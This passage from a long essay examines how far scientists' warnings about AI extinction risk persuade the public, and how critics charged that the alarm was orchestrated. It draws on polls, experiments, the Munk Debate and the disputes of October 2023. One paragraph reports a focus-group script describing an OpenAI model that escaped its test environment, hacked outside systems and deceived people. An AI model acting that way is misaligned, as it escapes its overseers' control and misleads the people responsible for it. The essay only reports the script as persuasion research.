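Neither Sunak nor the White House said who had persuaded them, so surveys and experiments are the best evidence of how a speaker's identity affects belief. Nearly all of the relevant studies are American. Some measure how much people trust scientists, nonprofits and companies on AI, and others measure whether people accept a warning, but hardly any measure both.

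### Trust in AI scientists

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly surveys a representative panel of American adults. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used these surveys to compare views of AI scientists with views of scientists in general and climate scientists. In each survey, more than 1,500 people rated each group on 13 points, each scored from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable). The table gives the average scores most relevant to credibility.

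| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rate AI scientists 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. They therefore seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject, but are less sure about trusting them.

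Walter and colleagues attributed the poor overall rating mainly to a belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored lowest. This belief can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in trustworthiness is just as wide.

The result could help or hurt the credibility of Hinton and Bengio. They belong to the least trusted of the three groups, but people may treat them as exceptions because they warn about the thing respondents hold against the group. The survey asked only about AI scientists as a whole, so one respondent may have been thinking of a professor and another of an engineer at OpenAI.

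Average trust in AI scientists hardly changed between February 2024 (2.99) and February 2025 (2.97). Hinton won the Nobel Prize between those two surveys, but the averages show no sign that it made AI scientists in general look more honest.

AI scientists had one advantage over climate scientists, in that their ratings varied less with respondents' politics. In 2025 liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the overall scale. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". The last of these surveys came before Hinton's 2026 attacks on President Trump, which may have made conservatives harder for him to reach.

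### University researchers, nonprofits and companies

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), from late September and early October 2025. Respondents were asked separately about AI researchers at universities and at nonprofits. They trusted university researchers most for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

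FLI is a nonprofit, so it had no obvious reason to want universities ranked above nonprofits. Its interest is a bigger concern in the rest of the poll. Respondents read descriptions of very advanced AI that mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks", and the question about trust comes last in the published results. If the pollsters also asked it last, respondents had already read those warnings, which may have lowered their trust in the companies.

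Among adults very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted no one, compared with about 20% of all adults. The share was also well above average among conservatives (29%) and people who had never used AI (35%). So a campaign that relies on respected names may struggle with some of the people who already share its worry.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge of current AI with 16 questions. The quarter who scored highest favoured university researchers, although 26% of them trusted nobody. Those who scored lowest trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers and AI company staff about equally. So the difference between an independent scientist and a campaigner may matter mostly to people who follow the subject.

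Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports a survey of 2,036 people from around the start of September 2025. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, asked respondents whom they trusted to make sure companies develop AI with proper guardrails. Of those surveyed, 56% trusted independent experts, 51% nonprofits, 50% AI companies and 42% federal agencies.

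Fathom's conclusion that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry" is fair for government but overstates the lead over companies, which was six points overall and one point among Republicans (56% to 55%). Fathom wants independent experts to oversee AI, so it has a reason to present that lead as large.

Fathom's wording is a bigger problem for anyone comparing scientists with campaigns. Its category was independent experts "including those from groups representing the public interest", and FLI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) would both say they are such groups. Respondents who chose that answer could have been thinking of Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, or neither.

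University researchers already had an edge in public confidence well before the 2023 warnings. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, compared with 44% for technology companies. Nonprofits also scored slightly below university researchers, but the survey's example of a nonprofit was OpenAI, which few people would now group with FLI.

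These polls suggest that a university post gives a speaker a modest credibility advantage over someone from an advocacy organization. They don't show that people who trust university researchers in general believe a particular professor who says AI could kill everyone.

### Opinion before and after the warnings

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after CAIS released the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to effective altruism, surveyed about 2,400 Americans on their views of it. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted their answers to match the population by age, income, party and other traits. It posted the results on the effective altruism movement's online forum.

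An estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities says it showed respondents the statement, and its description doesn't mention signatories. If respondents saw no names, most Americans endorsed the statement without being told that Hinton and Bengio had signed it. Some will have known the names from the news, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the 59%.

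People who agreed did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

The way pollsters ask a question can greatly change the answers. In April, when people chose from verbal options, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when they had to give a number, only about 13% chose exactly zero. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from whether people treat 1% as nothing. Comparing polls with different questions is therefore a poor way to find out whether a warning worked.

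Rethink Priorities asked one question in the same form in both surveys, about how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. In June, 68% worried only a little or not at all, much as in April. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference, and the true change could have been zero.

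Between those two surveys, Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the Senate, and CAIS released its statement, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change, if there was one. FLI had published the pause letter before the April survey, so the starting figure already included any effect of the letter. The survey question is also a hard test for such warnings, because someone can come to believe that AI is a serious long-term danger without worrying about it day to day.

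Some evidence suggests that awareness rose earlier. In December 2022 and again in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of extinction risks, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Before being shown any material about AI, 6.9% mentioned AI in December and 12.3% in April. The Observatory suggested that press coverage of ChatGPT caused the increase. The pause letter may also have contributed, but Hinton's resignation could not have, because it came after the April survey.

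In 2025, some campaigners thought the famous warnings had had little effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement, and that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

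Trippenbach's argument makes a reasonable case that the warnings did not start a mass movement, but it is weaker evidence about belief, because a person can accept what Hinton says without ever searching for it. No one knows what the polls would have shown if the scientists had kept quiet. Trippenbach also works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, so the argument supports the foundation's own strategy.

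### Why people disagreed with the statement

People might disagree with the extinction statement because they distrust those behind it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which 1,101 new respondents said whether they agreed with the statement and explained why in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and an explanation could have more than one theme.

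| Reason given | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The themes do not include suspicion of the organizers. Nobody quoted in the published results says that companies were hyping their products or that donors had paid for the alarm. The closest criticism was of judgment rather than honesty, from a respondent who thought "these people" watched too many science fiction films.

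The follow-up suggests only that the orchestration charge did not come readily to people's minds when they read the words alone. The public may still have had such suspicions. If respondents saw only the sentence, they saw no organizer or executive to suspect, while critics in the press knew who had written and signed the statement. People also don't always know why they disagree with something, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged.

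Many of the objections were to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger respondents were more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43.3% versus 27.8%). A more trusted signatory might have persuaded some of these people that the comparison was fair, but shorter or different wording might have avoided the objection.

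### Does the speaker change the answer?

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory had 350 Americans each read or watch one of seven news items about the danger from AI, with 50 people per item. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction before and after. The largest average increase, 11 percentage points, followed a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner who had been warning about AI for about two decades. He used the article to call for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI. The article also prompted the question about everyone on Earth dying that made the White House press secretary laugh.

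Yudkowsky's Time article appeared to be very effective, although he is a campaigner with no Turing Award or university post. A second Time article, by Observatory founder Otto Barten and University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised the average estimate by only about 4 points. But the two articles made different arguments, and Yudkowsky's was much more alarming, so the difference in effect may have had nothing to do with who wrote them.

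The Observatory thought that trust in the news outlet mattered. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time placed some trust in that outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for two items from Fox News. AI became more prominent in the lists of extinction threats of 52% of participants after The Economist's item and about 30% after the Fox items. But the Fox video raised extinction estimates about as much as The Economist's item did, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

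With 50 people per item, chance could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points between two items. The experiment also had no control group that read something unrelated. People who answer a question, read an alarming article and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some will raise their estimate to please them.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a much stronger experiment on a milder subject. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI was good for the environment, to read that it was bad, or to read nothing. The message came from a scientist for some readers and from a journalist for others. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

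The bad news lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The good news raised it by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the journalist. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, which was whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one difference could easily be due to chance.

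The content, by contrast, affected opinions beyond its subject. People who read about AI's energy use also became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar 2019 experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, in which the framing of the message had a substantial effect but the messenger had none.

This experiment is the best evidence that an expert's name adds little to a warning about AI, but it doesn't transfer easily to Hinton. The scientist was not famous and had given nothing up. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on scientific authority. The experiment also doesn't show whether an expert's word counts for more or less when the claim is about extinction rather than electricity use. It may count for more because nobody can check a claim about extinction, or for less because people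 find such a claim harder to believe.

A smaller study tested an argument based on company leaders' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

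In August the research firm dropped the three men and described an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect and wrote that what had sounded like conjecture in July now sounded real.

The comparison offers only tentative evidence, because different groups took part in each round and the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm's summary contains no numbers. Still, an incident has an advantage over an endorsement because listeners only have to believe that it happened, without deciding whether anyone is wise or sincere.

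The conservatives' reaction is surprising because Republicans in Fathom's poll trusted AI companies more than Democrats did, which suggests they would be more impressed by the companies' leaders. Perhaps people who trust companies to manage AI see less reason to fear it, or perhaps they trust the companies but dislike these three men. Either way, general trust in a kind of speaker does not reliably predict whether people will accept that speaker's warning.

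None of the three was an independent scientist, so the focus groups leave open whether Hinton would have done better.

The choice of message can matter too. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. They ranked last or second-to-last among most groups, and never higher than fourth out of six.

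That ranking shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure how many people each one convinces, so a warning about extinction could come last and still persuade a majority. The ranking does suggest that extinction is a harder subject for scientists to talk about than work, whatever their reputation.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, argued in Toronto that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google fired), argued against them. The event was part of the Munk Debates series, and the audience voted on the motion.

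Munk Debates' event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presented only one of the two speakers for the motion as a campaign leader. It introduced Bengio as one of the world's leading AI experts and winner of the 2018 Turing Award. It described Tegmark as a cosmologist and MIT professor who had "spearheaded with Elon Musk" the pause letter.

Before the Munk Debates event on artificial intelligence, about two-thirds of the audience agreed with the motion. According to *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), support then fell by three percentage points, and LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won because the rules award victory to the side that gains votes. Munk Debates stated in a notice (2023) that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. A net change of three points doesn't show how many people changed their opinions, because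 switches in opposite directions cancel out.

The change between the two votes is too small to interpret. The hall's voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and the people who replied may have differed from those who voted at the start. The audience had also paid to hear a debate about AI, so it was not typical of the public.

The audience voted on the motion, not the speakers, so even a large swing would have been little evidence of whether people credited Bengio separately from FLI. Unlike the experiments with a fictional Dr. Wilson, the debate set Bengio against an opponent who had won the Turing Award the same year he did, so a listener could not settle the matter by siding with the prize winner. Bengio and Tegmark kept most of the audience's initial agreement but did not add to it.

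### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning to a scientist and to an advocacy organization, though several have done something similar.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, one by Bill Joy, a software pioneer, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED news article that did not mention existential risk. Each author's text was different, so readers who found Russell more convincing could have been responding to his reputation or to his reasoning.

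In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), some participants read a packet of articles about severe dangers to society, while others read about AI systems in more or less humanlike terms. The researchers varied the content and language but did not set out to compare speakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about the risk, both before and after the event. The listeners had chosen to come, and no second audience heard the same talk from someone else.

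*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) uses the right method for testing whether a message's source affects how persuasive it is. Participants assigned the same policy all read the same message about it. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The researchers measured support for the policy before and after. Because only the label varied, any difference between the groups had to come from the label or from chance. The study found that the AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

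A researcher could do the same with the extinction statement, showing each participant the sentence with one of these descriptions. The statement is short, and many people and organizations actually signed it, so the researcher wouldn't need to deceive participants.

| What participants learn | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | How persuasive the words are alone |
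| Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, signed it | The effect of a scientist's name |
| The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it | The effect of an advocacy organization's name |
| The Center for AI Safety published it and Hinton signed it | Whether each name helps or harms the other |
| The Center for AI Safety published it and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it | Whether an executive's name causes suspicion |

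If people agreed more with a warning when they saw only Hinton's name than when they saw only CAIS's, they would be giving him credibility that the organization lacks. If they agreed less when they saw both names than when they saw only Hinton's, joining the campaign would have reduced his credibility. Repeating the test with Bengio, and telling only some of the people shown Hinton's name that he had left Google, would show whether the resignation made a difference.

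The experiment should measure more than agreement, since 59% of Americans may accept the sentence with no names attached, which leaves limited room for a name to raise the figure. Participants should also rate the source's expertise and honesty, and say what they think it hoped to gain. A name can only persuade people who notice it, so participants should try to recall the source at the end.

Measuring shielding requires another step, in which half of the participants who had seen CAIS's name, with or without Hinton's, would read a claim that the alarm was orchestrated, for example by wealthy donors and AI companies. Everyone would then say whether they trusted CAIS. The invented figures below show what a shielding effect would look like.

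| | Trust CAIS, no charge | Trust CAIS after the charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS alone | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| CAIS and Hinton | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

Here Hinton's name raises trust in CAIS by 5 points before anyone attacks it, which is an ordinary endorsement. Shielding is the damage his name prevents, measured by the difference between the two losses, which is 10 points. The researchers should also ask about trust in Hinton. If the charge lowered that too, Hinton would have lost some of the trust that CAIS kept.

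Such a study would need about 800 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shielding effect of 10 points at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 3,100 in each. Planning for a small effect would be wise, since the messenger hardly mattered in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues.

Even a large and careful experiment could not recreate how people judged Hinton in the spring of 2023. Most people were hearing of him for the first time that May, but participants today would be judging a Nobel laureate who has called for AI regulation for years and insulted a president. Researchers could add a version with an invented scientist whose history and ties they control. That would better isolate the effect of independence, but it would leave out the fame that brought Hinton an audience.

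## The charge of orchestration in 2023 and the scientists' replies

Critics in the press complained about who had organized the extinction statement, starting in the week it came out. The survey respondents who rejected the statement did not make this complaint. The critics agreed that the alarm served somebody's purposes but disagreed about whose. Some blamed AI companies, some blamed wealthy donors and the organizations they funded, and others blamed a set of beliefs about the future of humanity. Evidence against one of these accusations may not count against the other two.

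### Fear as a business strategy

Wong (2023) made the fullest early case against the companies in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published three days after CAIS released the statement. The Atlantic also ran the article under the title "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

Wong and the people he interviewed thought companies gained from talk of extinction in several ways. It was free advertising, because a product that might end humanity must be very powerful. It gave executives a defence, because they could later reply that they had begged for regulation. It drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as biased medical diagnoses and sexist recruiting software. It also gave companies a part in writing the rules. Meredith Whittaker told Wong that they would "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" a new agency. Wong recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had welcomed "the right regulation"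 in 2018, and that Sam Bankman-Fried had asked Congress for clear rules on cryptocurrency the same year his exchange turned out to be a fraud.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, made a narrower charge in an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

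If a licence to train a large model cost, hypothetically, $10 million in audits and legal fees, a company that spends billions would barely notice, but a start-up or a university group might have to give up. Developers who give their models away cannot comply with a rule that makes them responsible for every use, because they cannot monitor or recall the copies.

In the same interview, Ng said that thoughtful regulation would be much better than no regulation, but that no regulation would be better than what many countries were heading towards. 80 Level, a trade site, quoted both points, while Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reported only the second.

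The companies' conduct gives this charge some support. They were lobbying heavily, and Altman had asked for regulation in Washington and then threatened to leave Europe over regulation there. But Wong acknowledged that Altman had written about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product to advertise. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS also told Wong that the "AI arms race between these corporations" had to end, a demand that someone working on their behalf would be unlikely to make.

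The advertising part of the charge is also hard to test, because a critic can accuse executives of salesmanship if they warn about AI and of hiding the danger if they offer reassurance. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised a more useful question when she asked Wong why executives are still building AI if they think it is so dangerous. A sincere executive could reply that a rival would build it anyway, but a cynical one would give the same reply, so the answer does little to show whether an executive believes the warning.

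### Donors who chose which worry to fund

The charge against donors became easier to believe after November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. He had been one of effective altruism's best-known donors. A commentary in Fast Company Middle East argued that ChatGPT, released the same month, gave the movement a chance to win back respect by convincing the world that AI was an existential risk. The writer accepted that most effective altruists were "earnestly alarmed", but thought they had been too eager to spread speculative ideas.

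The most plausible version of this charge is that donors influenced the debate by choosing whom to fund, without telling anyone what to say. Suppose 100 researchers have various worries about AI, and ten of them fear extinction. If a donor pays for salaries, conferences and a press officer for those ten, the public will hear far more about extinction than about any other worry, even though no researcher has changed their mind. Listeners would then overestimate how many researchers fear extinction.

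FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn signed the extinction statement, as did Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of the grants made by Open Philanthropy, which funded FLI. Donors trying to hide their part in a campaign would probably not have signed its public statement, so it seems more likely that the two men were funding a cause they believed in.

A critic would need evidence that the money came before the concern to show that donors manufactured it. David Krueger, who proposed the statement, says he was already worried as a student, long before CAIS existed. It is much more likely that donors amplified an existing concern, and listeners have reason to take that into account even if everyone they hear is sincere.

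### An ideology of the far future

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres blamed the extinction statement on the ideas of seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. Gebru also objected that some of those warning about AI had invested billions of dollars in AI companies. She and Torres think this is less contradictory than it looks, because the same movements hope that advanced AI will bring a utopia and fear that it will bring extinction.

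The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues made a similar connection in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024). They quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers extinction and anything that would "drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. By this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

A calculation illustrates the critics' concern. Suppose 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who accepts this calculation will put almost any work to prevent extinction, even work with very little chance of success, ahead of work on problems such as discrimination by recruiting software.

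But the extinction statement does not depend on that calculation. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive within a few decades, the expected loss is about 80 million people, without counting anyone not yet born. Someone who has never heard of longtermism could call that a global priority. The disagreement is over the 1%, and the critics' better argument is that the movements encourage their members to accept such figures on weak evidence.

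Whittaker combined this charge with the one against companies. According to Business Insider, she wrote in October 2023 that believers in existential risk were pushing a "quasi-religious ideology", and that big technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. The two charges can conflict, since one portrays executives as cynics and the other portrays them as believers. Whittaker avoided the conflict by treating the believers and those who profit as different people.

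### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, had already divided those alarmed about AI in this way. His essay of nearly 7,000 words, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), came out on 6 June (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). In it, he borrowed a pattern that economists had seen in American Prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold illegal drink.

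In the case of AI, Andreessen's Baptists were people who truly believed in the danger: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and Baptists are naive. He cited the American banking reforms of 2010, which reformers wanted as a way to break up the largest banks, and wrote that those banks had since grown much larger.

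Andreessen put the scientists among the Baptists, the true believers. He did not name Hinton, but he wrote that some of them were "actual innovators of the technology", in a passage that linked to Metz's story about Hinton leaving Google. He wrote that bootleggers use Baptists "as cover" even when the Baptists are genuine, and even when they are right. He came close to claiming that the scientists shield the companies.

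He then questioned the believers' motives after all, offering three explanations. The first was vanity. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin" to explain why people who warned about AI kept building and funding it. The second was money, since universities, think tanks and activist groups paid people "to be doomers". The third was that AI risk had become a cult, which had drawn in some real industry experts and many wealthy donors, including, until recently, Bankman-Fried.

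Andreessen's essay contains all three versions of the charge, but they apply to Hinton very unevenly. Hinton had stopped building AI for Google, so the contrast between words and actions fitted Altman much better. Hinton had also retired from a well-paid job rather than taken one as a professional pessimist. Vanity and group influence remain possible, but Andreessen had no evidence about Hinton in particular.

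Some of Andreessen's evidence that people are paid to attack AI was also poor. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen made a different argument, that people were giving weight to the inventors' warnings through an implicit "appeal to authority". He compared the inventors with the physicists who had campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and who he thought understood physics very well and society very badly. This is a fair objection to treating a Turing Award as proof of skill in forecasting. It is weaker against Hinton's argument that digital systems can share what they learn faster than people can, because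 that argument is about computing.

His interviewer asked Andreessen why the same objection did not apply to him, as an inventor of web browsers. Andreessen replied that he was only one voice among many and was not the one predicting sweeping change. Yet his essay had promised an economic boom, an end to many diseases and an infinitely patient tutor for every child.

### The exchange of October 2023

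The argument became personal in late October, just before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. A week earlier, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Over the weekend of 28 October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied in a long post to Max Tegmark, the president of FLI. Futurism reported that LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of their own industry.

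In the same post, LeCun gave the scientists a different role. According to the text reproduced in a forum thread called *Regulate Us!*, he wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If the scientists' "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, he wrote, a few companies would control AI. He added that most academics favoured open research, and called Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions".

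On Monday 30 October the Australian Financial Review published its interview with Ng. The headline, reproduced in Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), was blunter than his remark about companies creating fear. When the interviewer brought up Altman, Ng declined to discuss him specifically, saying he could not read his former student's mind.

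Hinton replied on X, describing Ng as claiming that the idea of extinction by AI was "a big-tech conspiracy". He offered his own departure from Google as "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", saying he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat.

That summary was stronger than what Ng had said. Ng had accused companies of spreading fear for commercial reasons, which they could do with an idea that came from honest scientists. He had also said in June that he respected Hinton and Bengio. In his newsletter letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but felt an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" because he thought so highly of some people who disagreed. He planned to talk to several of them. In the same letter he cited Wong and Andreessen with approval.

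LeCun replied to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by putting AI research "under lock and key". As the word "inadvertently" shows, LeCun was not accusing his two friends of being part of a plot. Hinton's resignation from Google therefore did not answer this criticism, because someone can leave the company for good reasons and still strengthen the case for rules that it would like.

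According to VentureBeat, LeCun thought that even some technology leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong, and that they believed they could be trusted with AI but the public could not. He wrote that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk", but then said that lying was "a big word" that he had not used himself.

LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because his employer, Meta, had released its Llama 2 model openly in July and a ban on open models would have hurt the company. Hogg reported that in the week of the exchange Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared fear of AI to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle. LeCun's argument about open research may still be right, but a listener who discounts Altman's claims because of his employer's interests should discount LeCun's for the same reason.

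### Bengio's position

Bengio's clearest answer to these charges is in his own essays. In June 2023 he wrote that the safest path was to put the most powerful AI under international organizations that did not serve "a single company or country". He also wanted governments to share out the profits from AI for everyone's benefit. AI companies would lose a great deal under these proposals, which makes the proposals better evidence against a corporate plot than anything in Hinton's post.

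However, the same essay partly supports LeCun's complaint. Bengio wanted to restrict access to superhuman systems until someone showed they were safe. Like the limits he suggested to the Senate, such a rule could hurt open developers most, especially if governments never created the international bodies. Bengio intended to take power away from the companies, but LeCun's point was about what would happen if lawmakers adopted only part of the plan.

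They also disagreed about timing. LeCun told Fortune (2023) in June that discussing AI safety was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had invented yet. He suggested that Hinton and Bengio lacked imagination. Bengio's essay addresses a very similar comparison, to the Wright brothers. He wrote that he used to think the same, but that a technology with more than 100 million users was well past that stage and governments take years to make rules.

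In July 2024, Bengio questioned the other side's motives in turn. He wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that calls to speed up AI often came from "extremely rich individuals and corporate tech lobbies" with money at stake. He still called LeCun a friend and said they had debated many times.

In the same essay he answered people who had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because they said it distracted from present harms. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet in case they distract from child labour. The comparison is only partly convincing, because officials have limited time and Wong's sources described companies that wanted to direct how they spent it. But it is a reasonable reply to a request that a scientist stay silent.

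### How far Hinton's reply reached

Hinton offered his resignation as evidence. To see which explanations for his warning it counts against, suppose that a listener considers four and treats them as separate, although in practice they could overlap. The figures are invented and assume that someone serving the companies' interests would have been much less likely than anyone else to leave Google.

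| Explanation for Hinton's warning | Belief before he left | Chance that he would leave | Belief after he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own judgment of the evidence | 40% | 0.3 | 48% |
| The companies' interests | 20% | 0.05 | 4% |
| The influence of donors and campaigners | 20% | 0.3 | 24% |
| A shared ideology | 20% | 0.3 | 24% |

Hinton's resignation from Google nearly rules out the idea that he was speaking for the companies, and it makes the listener more confident that he was using his own judgment. But the suspicions about donors and ideology also grow, from 20% to 24% each, because he was just as likely to leave under those explanations as under independent judgment, and one alternative is now nearly eliminated. A true believer might be more likely than others to give up a job for the cause, which would raise the figure for ideology further. If Hinton left mainly because of his age,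 as he later said, all four figures should hardly change.

His rejection of a pause is more relevant to the question of donor influence, because someone under the influence of FLI or its backers would probably have supported one. But it isn't evidence of who funded CAIS or FLI. Only the organizations' accounts and their donors' grant records can establish that, and a scientist who only signed a statement may never have seen them.

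One test of the charge of ideology is whether a scientist's argument needs the ideology's premises. Hinton talked about machines that learn faster than people and seek control within decades. Bengio thought of his grandson and counted severe damage to democracy and human rights among the catastrophes he feared. Neither argument depends on concern for trillions of future people. Still, part of the reasoning about control had circulated for years among the people Gebru and Torres criticize, so the movements may have influenced what Hinton and Bengio found plausible without changing their values.

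### Whom the critics spared

When a respected scientist endorses a group's message, critics who suspect orchestration can respond in three ways. They can *drop* the charge, in which case the scientist has protected the group. They can *spare* the scientist but keep attacking the group, in which case the scientist stays credible but adds no credibility to the group. Or they can *extend* the charge to the scientist, who then loses credibility by association.

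The table sorts the main critics by what they wrote or said about Hinton and Bengio. A critic who thinks the two men are wrong but accepts that their motives are honest still counts as sparing them.

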